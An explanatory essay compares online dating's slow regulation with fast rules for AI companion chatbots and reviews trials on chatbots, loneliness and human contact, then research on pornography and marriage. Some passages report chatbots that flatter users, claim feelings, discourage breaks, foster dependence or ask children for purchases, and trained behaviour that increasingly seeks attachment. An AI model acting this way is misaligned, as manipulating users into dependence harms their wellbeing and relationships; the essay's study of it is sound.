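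Of these measures, only identity checks have a published estimate of their effect. Bumble introduced optional photo verification in 2016, and Tinder did the same in 2020. In 2025 Tinder began requiring new users in some places to record a short video, which software compares with their profile photographs. Match Group reported that users came across 60% fewer "bad actors" as a result and that reports of them fell by 40%. These are the company's own figures and don't measure assaults or money lost, but they suggest the check made a large difference.

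Australia went further than the United States. After the Australian Institute of Criminology's survey, the government told dating companies to write a code of conduct or face legislation. The code took effect in October 2024, two years after the survey, and requires companies to look for signs of abuse, act against abusers and publish reports on this work.

### Did the delay matter?

Rules may have come late because most people could tolerate the harm. Approval of online dating rose mainly between 2005 and 2013, before most of these measures existed, so Americans evidently didn't wait for it to become safe. Many still considered it dangerous in 2015, but they could take precautions, such as meeting in a café, and could leave at any time. Earlier rules might also have achieved little. Safety advice is unlikely to stop an experienced fraudster, and a law on dating sites would not protect the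 majority of victims, who now meet their scammer on social media.

The harm may also have lasted because the rules came late. Match Group had a registry check in 2011 and still didn't use it on Tinder eight years later. Reports fell sharply after the company required video checks, which suggests that optional checks had left many bad accounts in place. If the FTC's account is right, the company was earning money from people it suspected of fraud. Users who had never met a scammer had little reason to demand better checks, and victims were often ashamed and had little chance in court.

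The first explanation fits the public as a whole, but the second fits the victims better, because a harm that most users find tolerable can still ruin the few people it affects, and they had little influence over the companies. The case for earlier action is strongest for identity checks, which companies could have required years before they did, and weakest for laws that only made sites publish advice.

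### A faster response to AI companions

Governments have moved faster on AI companions, largely because of the deaths of young users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion companies. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused those deaths.

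These families had a legal advantage over Herrick. Section 230 is a much weaker defence in their cases because a chatbot's words come from the company's own software, whereas another person sent the men to Herrick's door. Character.AI argued instead that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the Setzer case go ahead.

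Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, thirteen months after the first suit. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. New York tightened its rules on companions later that month, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Eight states had sued OpenAI earlier in October, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

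New York and California passed two of the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes. In September 2026, California replaced part of its law, SB 243, with Adam's Law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's rules.

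| Rule | In force | Main requirements | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | A plan for users who mention suicide; regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A plan to prevent suicide content; disclosure that the chatbot is AI; extra protection for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
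| China | July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; no encouraging dependence at any age; safety assessments | Fines up to about $30,000; closure of the service |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | No "unsafe" features for under-18s, in twelve categories; age checks | Damages, shutdown or destruction of data |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks, time limits, parental controls and audits | Up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; families can sue |

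New York's first law took effect 21 months after Setzer's death, whereas Congress took eleven years to respond to Blackwell's murder. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* dates the first draft of China's rules to 27 December 2025, and the rules were in force less than seven months later. The gap between AI companions and online dating is smaller when measured from the products' first appearance. Replika opened in 2017, eight years before the first New York law, and New Jersey acted about thirteen years after the first dating sites. Legislators also tend to act faster to protect children than adults, and dating services were meant for adults.

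Some of the speed comes from acting before the evidence is in. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companions for harm to children and how they make money from the time users spend. The orders were for a study rather than a prosecution. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, report that the agency's chairman hoped the study would give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The FTC had not published its report by June 2026 and doesn't appear to have done so since.

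In the technology policy think tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) regards much of this legislation as moral panic. She counts nearly 100 state bills and objects that many copy the age checks and bans used for social media, which she thinks failed there. She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law includes much of what she wants, but also the age checks she opposes.

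### Harms that come from the product

On a dating site, the fraudster or attacker is another user, and the company fails by not keeping that person out. Many of the new rules for AI companions cover what the product itself does. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law also covers chatbots that ask a child for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Romance scammers make similar requests, but with a chatbot the company would receive the money.

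Dependence on the product is the clearest difference from online dating, because an AI companion is itself the partner and the company earns more if the attachment lasts. China's rules forbid companies to design services that replace real social contact, and require them to show reminders to users who seem dependent, including one after every two hours of continuous use. Adam's Law sets default limits for children of one hour at a time and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. It also requires the chatbot's memory of past conversations to be off by default, because memory helps make a companion feel like someone who knows you.

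Users can also lose a companion when its maker fails, whereas couples who met on Match.com would stay married if the site closed. China requires companies to warn users before ending a service. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, one bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users again. Dating companies also hold intimate information, but they rarely have years of one person's confessions.

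The new American rules have gaps. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law repeals SB 243's special protections for minors, which included a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. As the statute is written, neither the old protections nor most of the new ones will apply during those six months, although other laws may cover some of the same conduct. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most specialist companion apps, are exempt from the safety audits until 2032. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that under New York's rules it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

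Nobody has yet measured whether any of these rules reduce harm, and they may not work in practice. Brinsa describes a test in which ChatGPT sent no warning to two of four linked parent accounts during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test was too small to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that parents can't rely on the alerts.

Adults have much less protection. In California, a companion must tell a lonely 45-year-old that it is software if he might reasonably mistake it for a person, and must refer him to a crisis service if he mentions suicide. But neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law stops it from telling him that it loves him and would miss him if he left.

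## Do AI companions replace human relationships or add to them?

A dating service succeeds when two users meet, get on well and delete their accounts. An AI companion can itself meet some of the needs a partner would, such as the wish for someone to listen after a bad day, so its use has no natural end point.

An AI companion can be a substitute, which people use in place of a human relationship, or a complement, which helps them have human relationships. The comparison with online dating depends mostly on which is more common, because a dating service that works adds a human relationship to someone's life.

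### How the companies make money

If a dating app charges $20 a month, someone who finds a partner after three months has paid $60, while someone still looking after two years has paid $480. The company earns more from the slow search, but it still needs a fair number of users to find partners and leave happy, because an app on which nobody met would lose its customers to rivals, and couples who met there recommend it to their single friends.

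A companion company has much less reason than a dating app to want its users to leave for a partner. If a man stops talking to his chatbot girlfriend because he has met a woman, the company loses his subscription, and he may not want to tell his friends that he used it. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, argues that the more attached users feel, the more likely they are to stay, pay and come back every day.

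How a chatbot makes money also affects how long its company wants people to chat. According to BYU Magazine's *AI Boyfriend*, most chatbots charge a subscription, and OpenAI and Google have explored advertising. If the subscription is a flat fee, someone who chats for four hours instead of one pays nothing extra and costs the company more in computing, so the company wants him to keep subscribing but not necessarily to chat longer. With advertising, the company earns more the longer he chats.

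Companies can also make chatbots that seek a relationship with the user without meaning to. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer in short, single conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought such a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In the paper's month-long trial, people liked this behaviour less as the weeks went on. Training on first impressions would therefore favour it more than users would after a month.

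### Practice, comfort and company

Defenders of AI companions reply that these products can lead people back to each other. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes an implicit promise that companions will ease loneliness or "train" people for real relationships. These are separate claims. If the training works, people should have more or better human relationships, as autistic adults did after rehearsing with the chatbot Noora. Easing loneliness may leave a person's relationships unchanged, and if someone has no one to talk to, a chatbot isn't replacing anyone. Some of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* used their AI partners for support between therapy sessions, and one said his had helped him through a painful break with a close friend.

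Comfort can also get in the way of finding a partner, because loneliness is one reason people go out. Suppose Maya is single and spends 40 of her 100 free evenings a year with other people. If each of those evenings has a 2% chance of starting a relationship, her chance of finding a partner within the year is about 55% (1 − 0.98^40). When she stays at home, she rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10. An AI companion lowers that to 4, so she goes out on only 25 evenings, and her chance of finding a partner drops to about 40%.

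A four-week trial would detect the improvement but not the loss, because Maya's chance of meeting someone would fall only from about 6% to 4% in that time, a difference too small to distinguish from luck with a few hundred participants. If talking to the same companion instead gave her the confidence to go out on 50 evenings, her chance would rise to 64%. Her chance depends on how often she sees people, so a study that measured time with others would be more useful on this question than one that measured only mood.

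### What the randomised trials found

The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots, which removes selection effects. In the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

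Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested an existing companion app, Replika. Half their participants talked to it for ten minutes a day, and the other half played word games such as Wordle.

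Two later trials also included people who had no chatbot. In one, described in the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), first-year students texted another student, texted a caring chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. In the other, reported in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral, while a fourth group used no chatbot.

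In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took chatbots away instead. They paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

| Trial | People | Length | Loneliness | Contact with other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Fell slightly, but everyone had a chatbot | Fell slightly, but everyone had a chatbot |
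| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | No clear difference between warm and cold chatbots in a combined score for loneliness and social ties | Covered by the combined score |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | No clear difference from word games | No clear difference in social health |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Fell only among those who texted a student | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | – | Same time with others, but less satisfying, with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one |
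| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Fell among those who gave up AI | More people seen in person |

When researchers compared a chatbot with an activity that didn't involve one, the chatbot did not make people less lonely by the end. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that students who texted a stranger became about 9% less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot called Sam did no better than those who kept a diary. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person, and the lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks being able to give something back may be what reduces loneliness.

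The test was somewhat unfair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, points out that the paired students had already met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A student texting a classmate might also hope to make a friend. The texting alone may therefore not explain the result, though that isn't a flaw if the purpose is to compare what people and chatbots have to offer.

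The Replika trial is weaker evidence that companions have no effect. Only 155 people finished it, so the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, far larger than most effects in this field. They found one difference. After one and two weeks, people who talked to Replika had a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games, but the difference was gone by the third week. The trial can't show whether such a wish would lead people to their friends or back to the app.

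In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The trial is often quoted as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk for longer. As with the Pittsburgh families, people who became lonelier for other reasons may have talked more as a result. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the falls.

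The randomly assigned conditions made little difference. At the end, people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely than people who typed, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Even this difference is uncertain, because the estimate adjusts for how long people talked. The voices led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment partly undoes the random assignment.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

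Evidence that chatbots can create attachment is stronger. In the British trial, people with warm chatbots were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people with cold ones, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. But they found the warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed, and felt less understood by them. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

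Psychologists associate addiction with wanting something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. These are mild signs in ordinary adults, not diagnoses. The warmest version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, so a company that wanted to keep its users would not make its chatbot as warm as possible.

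The attachment did not make people's social lives measurably worse. After four weeks, people with warm chatbots scored 0.04 standard deviations better on loneliness and social ties than people with cold ones, with a margin of error from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. This rules out all but a tiny harm from warmth within a month. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison can't detect harm that both kinds cause.

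Ibrahim and colleagues found that people whose chatbot kept agreeing with them were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact (5.51 out of 7) than people with a neutral chatbot (5.70), though they spent just as much time with others. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to account for part of the lower satisfaction. If the difference lasted for years, people might start to see less of their friends. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three of the study's chatbot styles, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

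### Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks

The trial in which people gave up AI is the best evidence among these trials that chatbots displace human contact. People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant past about four in every 100 others. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. According to the paper's summary, they spent more time socialising too. The average difference in socialising time could have been due to chance, but it grew clearly over the two weeks.

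These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked a friend, relative or colleague something they would normally have asked the chatbot. Someone might, for example, call their mother to ask about a recipe. This suggests that general-purpose chatbots may replace human contact too, and that the contact lost may be small exchanges that people don't think of as a relationship.

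The trial has several limitations. Participants knew they had given up AI, and many probably expected to become more sociable. The trial accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded those who would have found it hardest. Only 8% of those who stopped for two weeks wrote about turning to people instead of AI, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later, but by then 183 of the 625 had stopped answering. Someone who confides in a companion every night might lose their main source of comfort by giving it up, without seeing other people any more often.

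Robert Kraut, who led the 1990s study of Pittsburgh families, also worked on this trial. Results on chatbots may become outdated as quickly as his first results on the internet did. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which are both far less capable than the models behind the companions of late 2026.

None of the six trials measured dating or finding a partner as a main outcome. All lasted a month or less, and in those that gave people a chatbot, most conversations took about five to ten minutes. Given their results, such light use probably doesn't change most adults' social lives much within a month. We can't infer from them how a man is affected by spending three hours every evening with a chatbot girlfriend, and 72% of participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion app.

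### Relief after fifteen minutes

Chatbots relieve loneliness for a short time. The main evidence is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness and then spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. One group had a companion called Jessie, another had a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and a third had an assistant that could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. All three chatbots used the same model, so the comparison tests which features make a difference.

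The AI companion Jessie reduced loneliness, while the general assistant reduced it only slightly, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. In the same series of studies, talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. According to De Freitas, a companion helps because it makes people "feel heard" by giving them attention, validation and respect.

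The other person in that comparison was a stranger, though, and most people would rather call a friend after a bad day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) has the same limitation in its laboratory experiments. It found that support from an AI is better only when people have chosen it, but shifts their preferences even when they haven't. The researchers accept that a friend might do better than a stranger, because friends share a history.

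The psychologist Nicholas Epley doubts that chatbots create any real connection. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he said people who talk to a chatbot don't get the "sense of being known" that they get from talking to a person. Epley and De Freitas may both be right, because a person can feel heard for a quarter of an hour without feeling known. The longer trials fit that reading. Sam improved the students' mood without making them less lonely two weeks later, and in the British trial the mood boost from a warm chatbot shrank over the month.

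The Harvard experiments measured feelings before and after a conversation, so they support the claim about how Maya feels tonight but provide no evidence about whether she goes out next week.

### Following users for a year

Two studies have followed people long enough to see slower changes, but neither assigned anyone to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which the UBC psychologist Elizabeth Dunn worked on, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated.

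That result is based on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore about as good as the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and Dunn says only that companionship from AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

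The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), directly measured time spent with people. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those most involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they asked about time with other people only in the second survey. A woman who turned to Character.AI after her closest friend moved away would produce the same pattern. The link is also weak. Someone whose involvement was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Nearly two thirds of the original users had dropped out of the study. Fewer than 4% of those still using chatbots described theirs as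 a romantic or intimate partner, so the study covers friendship and role-play much more than romance. About a quarter of returning participants had given up chatbots, which suggests that for many users the habit passes.

By contrast, Hedrih (2025) reports that loneliness fell further among severely lonely Chinese college students who used Replika for five months than among students who had the usual psychological support activities. The Replika users also became less socially anxious, as the practice argument predicts, but this does not show that they saw more people. They used the app for far longer than participants in any of the trials above, though the strength of the comparison depends on how similar the two groups were at the start.

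### Satisfied with a chatbot

In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan surveyed 50 Americans with a partner they saw in person, 50 in a long-distance relationship and 50 in an intimate relationship with a chatbot. They concluded that AI relationships can be about as satisfying as human ones.

This overstates the finding, because the study compared satisfaction after adjusting for intimacy. A chatbot user and a married person who feel equally close to their partners are about equally satisfied, but chatbot users reported less intimacy, 5.70 out of 7 compared with about 6.2 in both human groups. More intimacy went with more satisfaction. Going by the published figures, this difference in intimacy alone would correspond to satisfaction roughly 0.3 standard deviations lower.

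The groups don't match well either. The researchers wanted human relationships that had lasted between seven and 18 months, but they report averages of 22 and 24 months, so the screening can't have worked as planned. More than half of the chatbot users said they would like the relationship to become physical, which suggests they still missed something a partner could provide.

Everyone in the survey was also still in a relationship with their companion. Surveys of current dating app users miss people who found a partner and left, which makes the apps look worse. Surveys of current companion users probably make companions look better, because they miss people who got bored or felt foolish and quit. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of an online forum for people with AI partners, has the same limitation. Members mostly reported less loneliness, constant support and better mental health,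 though some described dependence, or grief when an update changed their companion's character.

Users can be satisfied with a chatbot whether it replaces human relationships or adds to them. One young person in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said relationships with AI were "way better than those with human beings", because the AI is nearly always positive. Someone who feels that way has less reason to look for a human partner, but a satisfaction survey would count their experience as a success.

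### People who already have a partner

For people with partners, the danger is that an AI companion will harm their existing relationship. Many users have partners. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship.

A companion might help a couple if one partner can vent about work to a chatbot and come to dinner in a better mood, but it might harm them if they stop telling each other things. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this with 592 people, who described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. After a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot, they felt less need to talk to that person about the problem and expected that being understood would take more effort. Both effects were stronger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. Companions may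 therefore compete more with friends and relatives than with romantic partners, although the study measured what people expected, not what they did afterward.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether an AI companion replaces human relationships or adds to them. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who has a romantic relationship with a customised version of the chatbot Claude. Her husband works a lot, her friends and family live abroad, and she has an autoimmune disorder. She says that without the chatbot she would be talking to herself or the dogs. The chatbot may be keeping a lonely marriage bearable, or it may be removing the pressure to change it.

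The husband's side is missing from that account, as the partner's side is from nearly all this research. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives attention to a chatbot instead of a partner or friend, the other person loses company too. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by the media scholar Arelí Rocha on how people manage a chatbot romance alongside their human relationships, but that research analyses how people talk about the романce. A study that surveyed both members of several thousand couples each year, where HCMST surveys only one, could show whether couples break up more often when a partner uses an AI companion.

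### Teenagers

For a 15-year-old, the alternative to a chatbot boyfriend is usually a first relationship that hasn't begun, along with the awkward conversations and rejections that come before it. Leidner's worry that people with AI partners won't learn to deal with conflict applies most to teenagers, who have had the least practice.

Practising conversation with a chatbot helps only if it resembles talking to a person. The idea is most appealing for teenagers, because a shy one can try out an invitation or an apology without classmates hearing about it. But most people given a choice preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, and a teenager who practises on one learns how conversation goes with somebody who is never bored or hurt. A chatbot that sometimes objected would be better training but probably less popular.

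Almost nothing is known about which effect is larger. The trials of chatbots recruited adults, and the closest thing to evidence about teenagers is the UBC trial, whose first-year students were surrounded by people their own age. Researchers can't ethically assign 14-year-olds to use a chatbot girlfriend, but they could copy the design Zhao and colleagues used and pay teenagers who already have companions to stop for a month or two, with their parents' agreement, then record how much time they spend with friends. It would take years of further surveys to learn whether these teenagers date later or less than others.

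### Isolated and disabled adults

The case for AI companions is strongest for people who realistically have no one else to turn to. Rob, another person in Tait's article, began his relationship with a chatbot while he was caring for two sick relatives and his usual support was failing. He said that if a good friend had offered to take him to lunch and listen, "absolutely, I would have pursued that". UBC's researchers similarly warn against applying their result to isolated people such as the elderly, who can't be paired with a nearby classmate. Some of the benefits users report are also serious. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves.

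Surveys find that companion users with few friends tend to do badly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who looked to companions for emotional support had lower well-being. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that companions can help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially among those with little human support.

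The surveys can't distinguish selection from displacement as the cause of this pattern. Selection could produce all of it, since people who are ill, housebound or bereaved have fewer friends, feel worse and have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Displacement could too, because someone with only two friends loses half of them when one friendship lapses.

A trial could show whether AI companions replace human relationships or add to them if it compared a companion with the help that isolated people might otherwise get. Researchers could offer several hundred housebound adults a companion, a weekly call from a volunteer, or both, and follow them for a year. They would need to count visits and calls from relatives as well as ask people how lonely they felt. A daughter who knows her mother has something to talk to in the evenings may feel able to call less often, and the mother could lose human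 contact without choosing to.

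## Do pornography and video games offer a closer comparison?

If people use AI companions mainly in place of human relationships, earlier substitutes for those relationships may predict the effects of AI companions better than online dating does. Pornography and video games are the obvious candidates, because researchers have studied how pornography relates to marriage and how video games changed young men's use of time. Someone can get sexual pleasure from pornography, or enjoy an evening playing a game, without arranging to see anyone.

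### Pornography and getting married

Malcolm and Naufal (2014), in *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?*, tested the idea that men have less reason to marry if they can easily get sexual satisfaction. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans that asked detailed questions from 2000 to 2004 about internet use. Of the 1,512 men aged 18 to 35 in their sample, 41% were married, and about 7% said they had looked at pornography online in the past 30 days.

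The men who had looked at pornography were about 7 percentage points less likely to be married, after adjustment for age, income, education, work, churchgoing and moves between cities. That gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It could also arise because marriage leads men to watch less pornography.

To deal with this, Malcolm and Naufal used the size of the place where each man lived as an instrument. Cities had faster and cheaper internet in those years, which made pornography easier to watch. But cities also have more expensive housing and attract different people, and the method attributes any remaining difference in marriage rates between city and country to pornography.

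The published estimates imply an impossibly large effect of pornography on marriage. With each step towards the countryside on a ten-point scale, the share of men who viewed online pornography fell by 0.40 percentage points, and the estimates imply that the share who were married rose by about 2.13 points. Dividing 2.13 by 0.40 gives 5.3, which would mean that viewing pornography lowers a man's chance of being married by about 530 percentage points, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100. Another of the study's statistical models puts the effect at about 40 points.

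City size is also a weak predictor of who watches pornography. The paper reports an F-statistic of 12.1, above the usual minimum of 10, but that figure appears to cover all the variables together. For city size alone, the published numbers imply an F-statistic of about 3.

Malcolm and Naufal also compared pornography with other uses of the internet. In one model, the estimated effect on marriage was −63 points for pornography sites, −59 for sports, finance and news sites, −57 for health sites and +54 for religious sites. They consider the larger figure for pornography a sign that it has a special effect. But it is implausible that reading the news keeps men single almost as much as pornography does, so the method probably produces an effect of about 60 points for almost any kind of site.

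The survey answers are doubtful too. Malcolm and Naufal cite another study in which 87% of young men used pornography, so many of the 93% they counted as non-users probably used it too. They accept that the case for their instruments is weak and don't claim to know the size of the effect, though they still think pornography reduces marriage. Bellou studied broadband over nearly the same years and found that young people married more where the internet spread faster.

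Perry and Longest (2019) had better data for *Does Pornography Use Reduce Marriage Entry During Early Adulthood?*, because they followed 1,691 Americans from their teens into early adulthood and could measure pornography use before people married. Young men who watched a lot were about as likely to marry as those who watched none, but less likely than those who watched a moderate amount. Among women there was no link. If pornography simply replaced marriage, the men who never watched it should have married most. But those men may be unusual in other ways, so the lower marriage rate among heavy users than among moderate users could still reflect some harm.

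Single men who watch more pornography also report a stronger desire to marry, according to *Use of pornography among single men is linked to an increased desire* (Ellwood, 2020). This counts against the idea that pornography satisfies the wish for a wife, but a stronger interest in sex could explain both.

### Pornography and divorce

The best-known evidence of harm to existing marriages comes from the sociologists Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer. *Beginning pornography use associated with increase in probability of divorce* (2016), an American Sociological Association release, describes an early version of their study. They used data from a part of the General Social Survey in which the same people were interviewed three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared married people who started watching pornography between two interviews with married people who watched none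 at either.

| Married people at the first interview | Divorced by the next interview, no pornography | Divorced by the next interview, began watching |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 11% |
| Women | 6% | 16% |
| Attended religious services less than weekly | 6% | 12% |
| "Very happy" in their marriage | 3% | 12% |

These differences are large, but the study can't establish whether the pornography use or the divorce came first. Suppose interviewers visit a married woman in March 2008. She divorces early in 2009, starts watching pornography that summer and reports both in March 2010. The study would count her among the people who began watching and divorced, even though the divorce came first. *Pornography Use and Romantic Breakup*, a later paper on the same question, acknowledges that earlier research, including Perry and Schleifer's, had not definitively shown that pornography use predicts a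 later break-up.

The result for very happy couples has the same problem. Perry suggests that an unexpected discovery of pornography could end a happy marriage. But if a very happy marriage ends within two years, something drastic has probably happened, such as an affair, and that could have led to both the divorce and the pornography use.

Women who stopped watching pornography were less likely to divorce than women who continued (6% compared with 18%). There was no clear difference among men, but few men stopped, so the study might have failed to detect one.

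*Does Viewing Pornography Reduce Marital Quality Over Time?* has the advantage of measuring pornography use before the outcome. It compares how often married people watched pornography in 2006 with the quality of their marriages in 2012, after adjusting for the quality in 2006. More frequent viewing predicted a worse marriage for husbands but not for wives. This is the best evidence of harm among these studies, but it is hard to square with the divorce figures, which show a larger increase for women.

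### Disapproval and secrecy

Some of the harm may come from what people believe about pornography. *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States* (Way, Grubbs and Kraus, 2026) reviews research showing that religious people are more likely to feel ashamed of their use and to consider themselves addicted, even when a clinician would not. Perry and Schleifer's result doesn't fully fit this, since people who attended services every week had almost no increase in divorce when they began watching. Perry attributes this to pressure from their communities to stay married, whatever pornography does to the marriage. If that is right, there could be a good deal of unhappiness in these marriages despite the low divorce rate.

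Whether the partner takes part also seems to matter. *But What's Your Partner Up to?* (Kohut, Dobson and colleagues, 2021) studied four samples of heterosexual couples and found that those who watched pornography together were more satisfied with their relationships and sex lives than those who didn't. People who watched alone were less satisfied only if their partner rarely or never did the same. Differences in sex drive accounted for part of this pattern, so the real problem may be a mismatch that predates the pornography. Couples who get on well may also be more willing to watch together.

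In *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance*, Sommet and Berent (2023) recruited more than 100,000 young adults for a French-language survey through a popular YouTube comedian and questioned some of them again over the next two years. When a man's pornography use increased, his girlfriend's or wife's sexual satisfaction tended to fall, while a woman's use had no clear relationship with her partner's satisfaction. Comparing each person with himself or herself at other times removed the effect of stable traits such as a generally high sex drive. But a man might use more pornography because his sex life is getting worse.

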